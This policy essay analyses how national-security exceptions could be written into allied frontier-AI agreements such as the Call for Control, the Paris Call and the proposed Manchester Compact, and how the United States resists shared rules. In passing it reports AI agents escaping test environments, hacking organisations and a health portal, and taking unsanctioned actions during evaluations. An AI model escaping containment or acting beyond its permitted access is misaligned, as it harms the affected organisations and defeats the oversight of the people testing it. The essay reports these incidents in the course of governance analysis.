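# National-Security Exceptions in Allied Agreements on Frontier AI Safety

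## What the principles cover and what a national-security exception does

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of joint statements on how companies and states should build, test and use the most capable AI systems. Most of these governments also run armed forces and intelligence services, which have their own uses for AI and need to keep some information about it secret. A national-security exception is any wording that frees a state from a shared rule on security grounds. It can be a single clause, and it may determine whether a duty to report accidents applies to a defence ministry's laboratory.

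Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that developers build on them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model can lose that status when a better one is released. Legislators who need a fixed threshold tend to use the amount of computation instead. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that example to place frontier models within the larger class of general-purpose AI. Neither test depends on who owns the model, so a model that a company trains for an intelligence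 agency can qualify just as a public chatbot can.

### Declarations, treaties and laws

Shared principles are statements that several governments endorse together on building, testing or using frontier AI, whether or not they are legally binding. Most so far are political declarations, meaning public promises by leaders or ministers. A government that breaks one loses some reputation, but no court can enforce the promise. A recent example is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which creates no mandatory testing regime, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, and Schwab and colleagues know of only one on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. A domestic law binds people and companies within a jurisdiction, usually with a regulator to enforce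 it. South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 is one such law, and the European Union's AI Act has the same effect across its member states.

Governments have reason to negotiate exceptions even from promises that nobody can enforce, because voluntary commitments tend to become binding in practice or in law. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect such commitments to turn into common assessments, standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. A Japanese expert told them that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Wording that a defence ministry accepts in a declaration could also appear in a statute some years later.

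The G7's eleven principles for AI developers and the texts agreed at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits contain no national-security exception. On 30 October 2023, the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) welcomed the principles and a code of conduct. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the principles as *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. Under the fourth principle, in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. Two days after the G7 statement, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. They resolved to cooperate on frontier risks while leaving room for policies that differ with "national circumstances".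 At Seoul in May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on severe risks, such as models that help non-state groups make biological weapons or that evade human oversight. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements.

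### Who bargains

The United States has the leading AI laboratories among the democracies. Five US companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters, in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Shared rules would help such a state if they put other countries' developers under the same testing burdens as its own companies. But it could lose freedom of action, and perhaps secrets, if those rules applied to its classified work.

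Its allies mostly buy frontier models rather than build them. Schwab and colleagues write that such a state has to "govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". An agreement could give these states test results and early warnings that they cannot easily produce alone. They might lose access to the best models if they press too hard. If they concede too much, they might sign rules that bind everyone except the government whose laboratories matter most.

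Britain is an unusual buyer because it is so good at testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best known of the government bodies that test frontier models. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the annual budget of the American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. But AISI has no statutory mandate, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit. British officials therefore depend on American goodwill for models to test.

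Disclosure could both harm and help security services. They want powerful models early, and they fear that disclosure would show an adversary which models they use and where those models fail. But they would also benefit if allies shared the faults they found, since a fault that one country's agency finds in a model is probably present in another agency's copy. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than a dozen. An exception could win them government contracts with fewer conditions, but it could also leave them facing a customer who demands secrecy and a regulator who demands a report.

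### Rules on use and rules on systems

A use rule limits what people may do with AI. For example, a government might agree that its agencies will not use AI to identify faces in a crowd without a judge's warrant. A system rule applies to the AI system itself, whoever uses it. Such a rule might bar developers from releasing a frontier model until an independent evaluator has checked that the model's operators can shut it down.

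The same exception affects these two rules differently. If a state exempts its intelligence service from the warrant rule, the service scans the crowd, and the harm falls on the people in it. That may be a serious wrong, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous in anyone else's hands. If the state exempts the service's model from the shutdown test, an undetected fault remains in the model wherever it is used. Schwab and colleagues explain that developers establish a model's capabilities in training and that every system built on the model inherits them. So if a ministry and a bank run versions of the same model, both may well have a fault that arose in training.

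Accidents can also happen before a model enters service. In July 2026, the same researchers recount, AISI and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. AISI alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Rules on surveillance or targeting would not have applied, because nobody had yet used the agents for either purpose.

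Some rules fall on both sides of this distinction. A requirement that a soldier be able to halt an AI-guided weapon limits both how an army fights and how engineers build the weapon. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions into bans on uses, bans on capabilities and bans on harmful outcomes. The distinction is still worth keeping, partly because bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one in the existing law of the jurisdictions they studied.

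### Six ways to write an exception

Incident reporting is a good test case because governments keep asking for it. The signatories of the September call want it, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* asks developers to be "quick to report incidents". Suppose an AI agent being tested on a defence ministry's closed network escapes and disrupts hospital computers in an allied country. The treaty sentences below are invented, and each gives the ally a different claim to know what happened.

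| Form | Invented treaty sentence | What the ally can expect to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Each Party shall notify the other Parties of any serious frontier AI incident within 72 hours." | Unclear: the ministry may argue that nobody meant the duty to cover defence |
| Blanket exclusion | "This Agreement, including the duty to notify incidents, does not apply to national-security activities." | Nothing |
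| Conditional exception | "A Party may delay notification if its law so permits, the delay is necessary and proportionate to protect a stated security interest, and an independent reviewer agrees." | A late notice, or a prompt one if the reviewer refuses |
| Self-judging clause | "A Party need not notify an incident where it considers that doing so would harm its essential security interests." | Whatever the ministry's government decides |
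| Withholding of sensitive information | "Each Party shall notify every serious incident but may omit details that would reveal military capabilities or intelligence sources." | That the incident happened, and an edited account of why |
| Separate agreement | "The Parties shall notify incidents involving military or intelligence systems only under the Security Protocol." | A fuller account if the ally belongs to the protocol, otherwise nothing |

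The early declarations contain no explicit national-security exception, which leaves it unclear whether they cover military AI. The Hiroshima principles list the public sector among the organizations they may address, so one could argue that they cover a military laboratory. The Seoul ministerial statement is narrower. In the text published by the Australian Department of Industry, ministers recognised a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That wording excludes a model that a defence ministry builds for itself and never sells, but presumably includes one that it buys off the shelf. However, the paragraphs that follow, on weapons and on evading oversight, contain no such limit, so a government could cite the statement to argue either that its in-house military models are covered or that they are not.

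A blanket exclusion leaves less to argue about, at least until someone has to classify a model that both an army and a hospital use. An exclusion in the agreement's opening article removes every duty at once, while one attached only to the reporting duty leaves in force the duties to test a model and keep it controllable. An exclusion reduces coverage, the share of risky frontier AI activity that an agreement reaches.

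A minister with a good reason for keeping quiet about the hospital, such as an unrepaired weakness that an enemy could exploit, would be entitled to delay disclosure under either the conditional exception or the self-judging clause. If the reason is bad, the conditional exception allows someone other than the minister to refuse the delay, whereas the self-judging clause lets the government that wants secrecy decide whether it needs it, so the ally has little to rely on except trust.

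Withholding leaves the duty in place but limits what the recipient sees. It has been part of frontier AI diplomacy from the start. In the chair's statement from Bletchley, *Safety Testing* (2023), governments planned to share the results of model evaluations "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". The statement cites national security as a reason to test models, but the same concern could also become a reason to withhold the results. Sixteen companies accepted a similar condition in voluntary pledges, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They may keep details from the public if publication would increase risk, but should still give them to "trusted actors", including the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For an American developer that is the US government, and an ally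 that only buys the model may not count as trusted.

Allies can use a separate agreement to share sensitive information within a smaller group. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. Its text, printed by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), provides for sharing information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Its members already trust these channels with secrets, but Germany and Japan, which are also close allies, are not members.

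### What governments have already written

The effect of an exception depends on the rules it applies to, and in most of the allied world those rules are thin. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, India, Kenya and the EU, which counts as one jurisdiction. They looked for four kinds of provision: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification of models, prohibitions and monitoring for breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 relevant instruments.

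Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The gap is clearest in evaluation, where six of the 136 provisions are binding and only two apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. Of the public bodies that evaluate models, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Duties to report incidents mostly rely on channels that legislators set up for other purposes. These figures come from a working paper that counts provisions, and the researchers caution that they show where there are many rules rather than where obligations are strong. The sample also leaves out the United States, whose rules matter most to the bargain.

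The researchers excluded every instrument on defence or national security, even where general-purpose AI was central to it. They explain that AI statutes frequently exempt those fields, so governments handle them under separate regimes, often through unpublished instruments. In other fields, when a thorough search turned up no rule, the team recorded a confirmed absence as a finding. They could not do this for military and intelligence AI because they could not tell a missing rule from a secret one, and any total would have been incomplete by an unknown amount. An allied government faces much the same difficulty when a partner asks for an exception, because it usually cannot see what, if anything, would replace the rule the partner wants to escape.

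## Agreeing general principles and leaving security use unsettled

Allies that cannot see each other's secret rules can still agree on what commercial developers should do. In the last months of 2026, Finland, Norway, France, Canada and Britain promoted texts roughly limited to that. These governments want humans to keep control of AI, outsiders to test frontier models, and developers to report serious incidents quickly. They have written little or nothing about what an army or an intelligence service owes its partners, and there is little evidence that they planned it this way.

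### Why governments without laboratories want rules

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia hosts no frontier developer, so an Australian official who wants to know how OpenAI trained such an agent, or what limits it set, has to ask a company under American law. If the agent had been working for an American intelligence agency, Australian officials would have seen the same intrusion but been less likely to get an explanation. They might still have learned something through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, a channel that Kenya, which also wants shared rules, does not have.

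The Medicare case was one of several that year. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country signed a joint text because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards need international cooperation.

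Dependence is the other motive. In a talk about computing power, published as *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister argued that a country should know where the things it cannot function without come from, who controls them and what happens if the supply stops. She was not talking about safety rules, and she said her point had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. Still, a health ministry that runs on a foreign model needs to answer the same three questions.

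For a government in this position, most of the danger it can see comes from commercial models. Rules for those models would be worth having even if it never learned what the American or French armed forces were doing. This helps explain why so many governments would sign a text that leaves out the armed forces.

### The Call for Control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. It has three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN member states should explore a new institution "able to set standards, enable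 verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The call is not binding, and, as the Hindustan Times pointed out, the signatories did not specify the thresholds that would trigger a meeting.

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland neither mentions military, intelligence or other government use nor makes an exception for it. Its testing demand is addressed to companies, so a defence ministry that trains its own model could argue that the demand doesn't apply to it, but a contractor training one for the ministry could not. The reporting demand covers serious safety incidents regardless of who was running the system. The threshold for calling states together depends on capability, so a classified model could trigger a meeting just as a public chatbot could, but only if outsiders found out about it. The closest the text comes to a rule on security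 use is a general statement that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law". This adds no new duty for armies, which must already obey international law, but it does make it harder to argue that the signatories had only companies in mind.

It is unclear whether the organisers left security use out on purpose, but they did make other omissions deliberately. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), which relays an interview Stubb gave to Politico, reports that he would personally like a body within the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb wants the United States and China to join eventually, and both choices make joining easier.

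The silence about armies may serve the same end, but Stubb hardly avoided the subject in public. He named the lethal use of autonomous systems as one of his three main worries, alongside AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks by agents. The drafters may have thought that the sentence on international law was enough, or they may have run out of time. Without a statement from one of them, the silence is evidence of what the signatories agreed but does not reliably show why.

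### The Paris Call and its "non-sensitive findings"

President Emmanuel Macron's meeting of 9 November produced a longer text, which companies signed alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society bodies. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta were not on the list.

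The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is to concentrate on misuse in the cyber domain and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the rest of the package:

- Developers will tell the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them.
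- Signatories will strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Governments plan confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks.
- Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

This too is a political declaration. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

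The evaluation commitment applies to "frontier models" without distinguishing civilian from military ones. ABC Color's account of the other commitments mentions no separate treatment for armed forces or intelligence services, though a news summary could easily leave out such a clause. Two phrases matter more than the lack of a reported exception. The first is in the promise to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each state decides which of its authorities is competent, and for a model on a classified network it might well pick the defence ministry that runs the model. The second is in the promise to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standardised format and build a public repository for them.

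The word "non-sensitive" is there for good reason. Publishing exactly how a model helped a tester design a pathogen, or a working attack on a power station's software, would help people who want to cause harm. But the signatories chose cyber and weapons misuse as priorities for testing, and findings in these fields are the most likely to be sensitive, so the promise to publish is weakest where they most want evaluations done.

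The sentence also leaves nearly every decision to the state that holds the result. Suppose three governments test the same model and each finds that it can break into industrial control systems. One publishes the score and the test method but withholds the attack. Another publishes only the score. The third announces that it has tested the model and found nothing it can release. All three have kept their word, because the sentence doesn't define "sensitive" or appoint anyone to review the decision. A fourth government that never tests the models its intelligence service uses has also kept its word, since "our evaluations" can only mean evaluations that took place.

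This is looser than an ordinary rule on withholding details, under which the ally at least learns that something happened. The standardised format could partly fix this if it included a field for results withheld and the general reason, so that readers could see the gaps. The signatories suggested that the repository might hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, and a form with such a field would fit among them.

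The promise to publish also does not require a government to share the withheld part privately with its allies. States need a separate arrangement for that, and Britain and Canada had made one the month before. According to the text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will use the Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports and work on compatible AI security standards. Their experts will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and look into swapping staff and coordinating evaluations. The governments say the arrangement builds on a "crucial national security partnership".

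Of the six states that signed in Paris on 9 November, only Canada belongs to the Five Eyes. Britain could therefore share a sensitive test finding through that alliance with Canada, but not with France, Finland, Norway or the Netherlands. Those four may have other ways to get it, but the Paris signatories' promise of publication isn't one of them. Bahrain's signature probably makes the problem worse, because a democracy that would trust Norway with a dangerous result may not trust Bahrain with it.

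### The Manchester Compact

Britain took part in the Paris meeting without appearing among the signatories. Three weeks later, on 30 November, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted a text of his own. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, and he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI there. 10 Downing Street set out its four guardrails in these terms:

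1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

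The compact was still a proposal at that point, with no agreed text, signatories or legal force. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. Burnham also had AISI publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. Politico reported, as relayed by enikos.gr, that he asked for the letter after a large cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and that he wanted it to include the institute's strongest concerns and be ready in time for the hearing.

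The guardrails neither exempt security services nor mention them. The second and third are about developers, so, as with the Call for Control, it is unclear whether they cover a ministry that builds its own model. The first is more ambiguous. Downing Street's wording was that AI "does what we want", and an autonomous weapon that reliably hits what its commanders want it to hit would satisfy it. Burnham's underlying principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, is much stricter if one takes "always" literally. A defence ministry adviser would want to know which of these a British negotiator meant.

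The same announcement gives some idea of how such matters get put off. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will oblige essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has not decided whether the state's own services should follow the new rules, but days after an attack on one of its largest departments, it promised an amendment committing it to a review. The bill is about cyber defence rather than frontier AI, so I would not take the parallel too far.

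### Who signed what

Both declarations stayed open to new signatories after their launch, so any list of signatories is accurate only for its date. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch of the September call. There were more leaders than countries because two were from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Some reports mistakenly gave the figure as 22 countries. The Manchester Compact has no column below because there was nothing yet to sign.

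| Government | Call for Control, list of 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, list of 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| France | Not listed | Signed |
| Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, European Commission | Signed | Not listed |
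| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | Not listed | Leaders took part, not listed |
| United States | Not listed | Treasury secretary took part, not listed |
| China | Not listed | Not listed |

On 23 September, InfoCom still listed France as missing from the September call, but the declaration France signed in November names the call as one of the preparatory efforts. A later report that counts France as a supporter therefore does not necessarily contradict the launch list.

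The signatories also include countries that are not democracies. Bahrain signed both texts, and Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the first. This hardly matters for a rule about testing commercial models, since an agent that escapes in Bahrain can do damage in Norway. It matters more when signatories discuss what their security services may keep secret, because a parliament, a court or a free press might catch an abuse in Norway that nobody would catch in Bahrain.

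The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have made promises in Paris that their own government has not. If an American agency asks one of them to keep an incident quiet, the request will conflict with the company's political pledge, but it will come from a customer and may be backed by a secrecy order.

### The case for leaving it vague

Diplomats can reasonably defend general wording as an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do without agreement on why. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least for now, and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was adopted by states with very different philosophies.

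Stix and Maas were writing about researchers, who were then divided over whether to worry about present or more distant harms from AI. Their idea applies fairly well to governments too. Norway may want incident reports because it fears losing control of AI, Singapore because it fears cyberattacks, and a developer because it wants its competitors to face the same duty. They can all sign a reporting rule, but a negotiator who first insisted on a common theory of AI risk would get no rule. Stix and Maas also warn that a young policy field becomes harder to change as interests and ways of framing the problem settle, so waiting could make agreement more difficult.

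A defender can add that the commercial rules also protect security services. If an independent evaluator finds a training fault before release, the ministry that buys the model benefits without disclosing anything. On this view, the unsettled part is smaller than it looks and consists mainly of models that states build for themselves and changes they make to commercial models after buying them.

This is a good argument for vagueness about reasons, but disagreements over security use are mostly about what states must do. If a navy's AI agent breaks into a foreign port's network, the port's government will want a report, and the navy may refuse to give one. The two could agree completely about why AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether the navy must report. If an agreement leaves that question open, the parties have not agreed on it, so "incompletely theorized" does not describe that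 part of the agreement.

The history that Stix and Maas recount supports the distinction. They describe scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. The scientists succeeded partly because they kept a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals. The human-rights precedent is also weaker than it first appears. States adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 but did not adopt the two binding covenants until 1966. Turning the principles into law brought in a security exception, because the covenant on civil and political rights allows governments to suspend many of their duties under it in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

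Something similar will probably happen with frontier AI, and quite early. A technical standard for incident reporting has to specify which systems it covers, and whoever designs the institution that the September signatories want has to decide whether "verification" extends to military laboratories. Postponing these decisions may help if governments get used to reporting commercial incidents and find that it does them no harm. But it may also make the security services harder to include later, because they can present their absence from a running system as normal, and the partners who want them in will already have made the easy concessions.

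### What the critics want instead

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement would probably be more effective than a declaration against an agent released by a company. It would be less effective against a government's own agent, since prosecutors would have to bring a case against their own state or an ally.

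Critics in Britain complain that the principles are unfinished. One of Politico's sources said Burnham and his team were still working on the four principles over the weekend before the Monday hearing, and enikos.gr describes the result as hurried. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, said that week that the principles needed a great deal more work. A Labour MP called the British approach a mess and claimed that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham's allies reply that he does not make big interventions on subjects he has not thought about deeply.

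Some people in the British government have a more gradual plan with two stages. The first is to agree technical standards, many of which are already under discussion and which AI companies could largely police themselves. The second is a formal global agreement, probably reached against resistance from the United States, China or both. Self-policing is poorly suited to security use because a company has no authority over an army that bought its model. The plan therefore leaves security use, the hardest issue, to the formal agreement, which is less likely to happen than the standards.

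The timetable makes it harder to settle security use. Burnham told MPs that November 2027, when the G20's leaders are due in Manchester, would be too late to agree safeguards. Yet Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expected only something very general in Miami, and thought officials would begin the real bargaining over the winter and in March. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at AISI until August, thought that fully developed standards would take years. A British negotiator who wants a text by spring has a strong reason to leave the armed forces out of it, and the American administration, which resists international regulation in general, is unlikely to ask for their inclusion.

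## The American case for national discretion

The Trump administration would rather have no common rule on frontier AI than a common rule with an exception. Its officials think each government should judge the risks for itself, and they brought that view to the G20 and the G7 in 2026. This position makes a national-security exception unnecessary, because there are no commitments to be exempt from. In practice, the result is much like a self-judging clause that covers all of frontier AI, including commercial models.

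### Why Washington wants each state to decide

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration had given its reasons a year earlier in its AI Action Plan. The plan supports cooperation among like-minded countries but says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

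Helberg left some room for cooperation. He said governments were discussing whether to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not yet decided how. He objected to bodies that govern more than to allies sharing information about a particular harm.

The administration can also argue that one government can act quickly. Médias24's *Sam Altman (OpenAI) au G7* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the department considered them a national-security risk. Anthropic took both models offline the same day, probably sooner than seven governments could have agreed that there was a problem.

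Competition with China is another argument for national discretion. The United States leads in frontier AI, and a shared limit that China ignored would slow the United States and help its rival. Allies that prefer American models to Chinese ones would lose too. Helberg made a related argument in Brussels in April, when he said European regulation was pushing American companies away and leaving Europe with a technological lag that would take years to reverse.

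The best argument for waiting is that governments that built an institution now would design it around a technology nobody understands well, staff it for conditions that will soon have changed, and then be slow to correct it. This argument does not depend on China. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* makes it while reporting that Washington would ask the G20 to create no new institutions for governing AI. A White House official announced the request before a G20 meeting in North Carolina at the start of September. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States can keep a sentence about new institutions out of a communiqué by refusing to accept it.

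These arguments are stronger in some forums than in others. The worry about Chinese influence is reasonable at the UN or in a technical standards body, where China has a seat, but it has little force in the G7, which includes neither China nor Russia. The worry about falling behind applies to rules that delay a model's release, and much less to an arrangement for sharing test results. France proposed such an arrangement to the G7 in autumn 2026, and that episode shows how much of the American position remains when the arguments about China matter least.

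### How France's G7 proposal failed

G7 ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under France's presidency. They acknowledged that AI models could carry some risks and that malicious actors could misuse them, and promised a response favourable to innovation, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique*. They also agreed to keep discussing how to assess AI risks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*.

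The leaders' summit at Evian in June seemed to go better. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an international forum to set standards for testing. Chris Lehane, his head of public affairs, told reporters that the G7 and its guests were converging on the idea and that the United States favoured it, but he spoke for a company, so his account is weak evidence of the American position. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules, but that nothing binding followed.

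Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, tried to turn this interest into a commitment. She held ministerial meetings in September and October and asked the other members to set up a high-level group to assess the safety of the most advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. The fullest account is Politico's, relayed in Greek by Κουνέλη (2026) in *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* called the October meeting the digital ministers' first since May, so the September one may have been less formal.

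The October meeting was held online on the 20th, and the United States attended. It ended with a chair's statement, which 春夏冬 (2026) describes in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. The ministers discussed unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They also considered what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release. The statement calls for a coordinated approach among the seven to information about risks and incidents, and includes the high-level group only as an option.

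A chair's statement is a record by the country running the meeting and, unlike a joint statement, does not commit the others. But Jiji Press reported the next day that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" and to consider common methods for assessing risk.

Two weeks later Le Hénanff gave a gloomier account to the French Senate's economic affairs committee, at a hearing that Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi : quels sont les impacts de l'IA ?* (2026) dates to 4 November. She said the United States was not ready at this stage to issue a joint statement with the other six and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this and said France would carry on with its European partners. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* adds that France would rely on INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation, and Inria, a public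 research institute for digital science.

A White House official told Politico that France had proposed a body without clearly defined responsibilities, which the administration feared would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

The complaint about unclear responsibilities has some basis. Le Hénanff described a group that would assess models, whereas the chair's statement describes one that would ease coordination between existing parts of the G7, for instance during a serious, fast-moving incident. These jobs need different staff. There is still a reason to want a coordinator. A footnote in the statement lists four existing G7 channels: a digital working group, a cybersecurity working group, a group of financial cyber experts, and another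 cyber group under the foreign ministries. An escaped agent that attacked a bank could concern all four. The United States asked the others to wait when it could have asked for a tighter mandate, which suggests that vagueness was not its only concern and that it also wanted to reach its own conclusions first.

Neither the official, in giving reasons, nor Le Hénanff, in describing the American position, mentioned classified systems, so a clause exempting intelligence agencies from the group's work would have addressed none of the stated objections. There may have been unstated ones, and officials who worry about secrets may not want to say so to a reporter.

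Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December, the last month of France's G7 presidency. The United States, which refused the joint statement, takes over the presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda for the next attempt if there is no agreement by then.

### Access as an offer and a threat

The June order on Anthropic's models showed allies that they could lose access to advanced models. It applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could comply only by suspending both models for every customer. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, who said that countries cut off from advanced models could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position". According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge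 AI* (2026), the Americans cited national security without specifying the concern, and Anthropic did not think the concern justified the order. Allies could not contest the order because no agreement gave them a right to the models or to an explanation.

The order came days before the Evian summit, where G7 leaders discussed a way round it. Under a "trusted partners" scheme, selected countries or companies outside the United States would get access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. President Macron expected progress within weeks, but diplomats were more careful, calling the conversations "delicate and evolving" in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The scheme was still under discussion at the summit.

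Such a scheme would give Washington more leverage over its allies. Suppose an ally wants American agencies to report accidents with their own models, and also wants its hospitals and banks to have the best available tool for finding flaws in their software. The first request annoys the government that decides on the second. Washington would not have to make a threat, since the ally can remember what happened in June. And if the trusted partners are individual countries or companies, each has a reason to protect its own place on the list, which makes it harder for them to bargain as a group.

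The Europeans at Evian already behaved somewhat like this. The National reported that they were expected to avoid the feud between Trump and Anthropic and to lobby for Europe to be considered a trusted partner. Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist", but he thought it was good that US officials recognised the models' dangers. He asked for wider access and smoother cooperation between the relevant government agencies.

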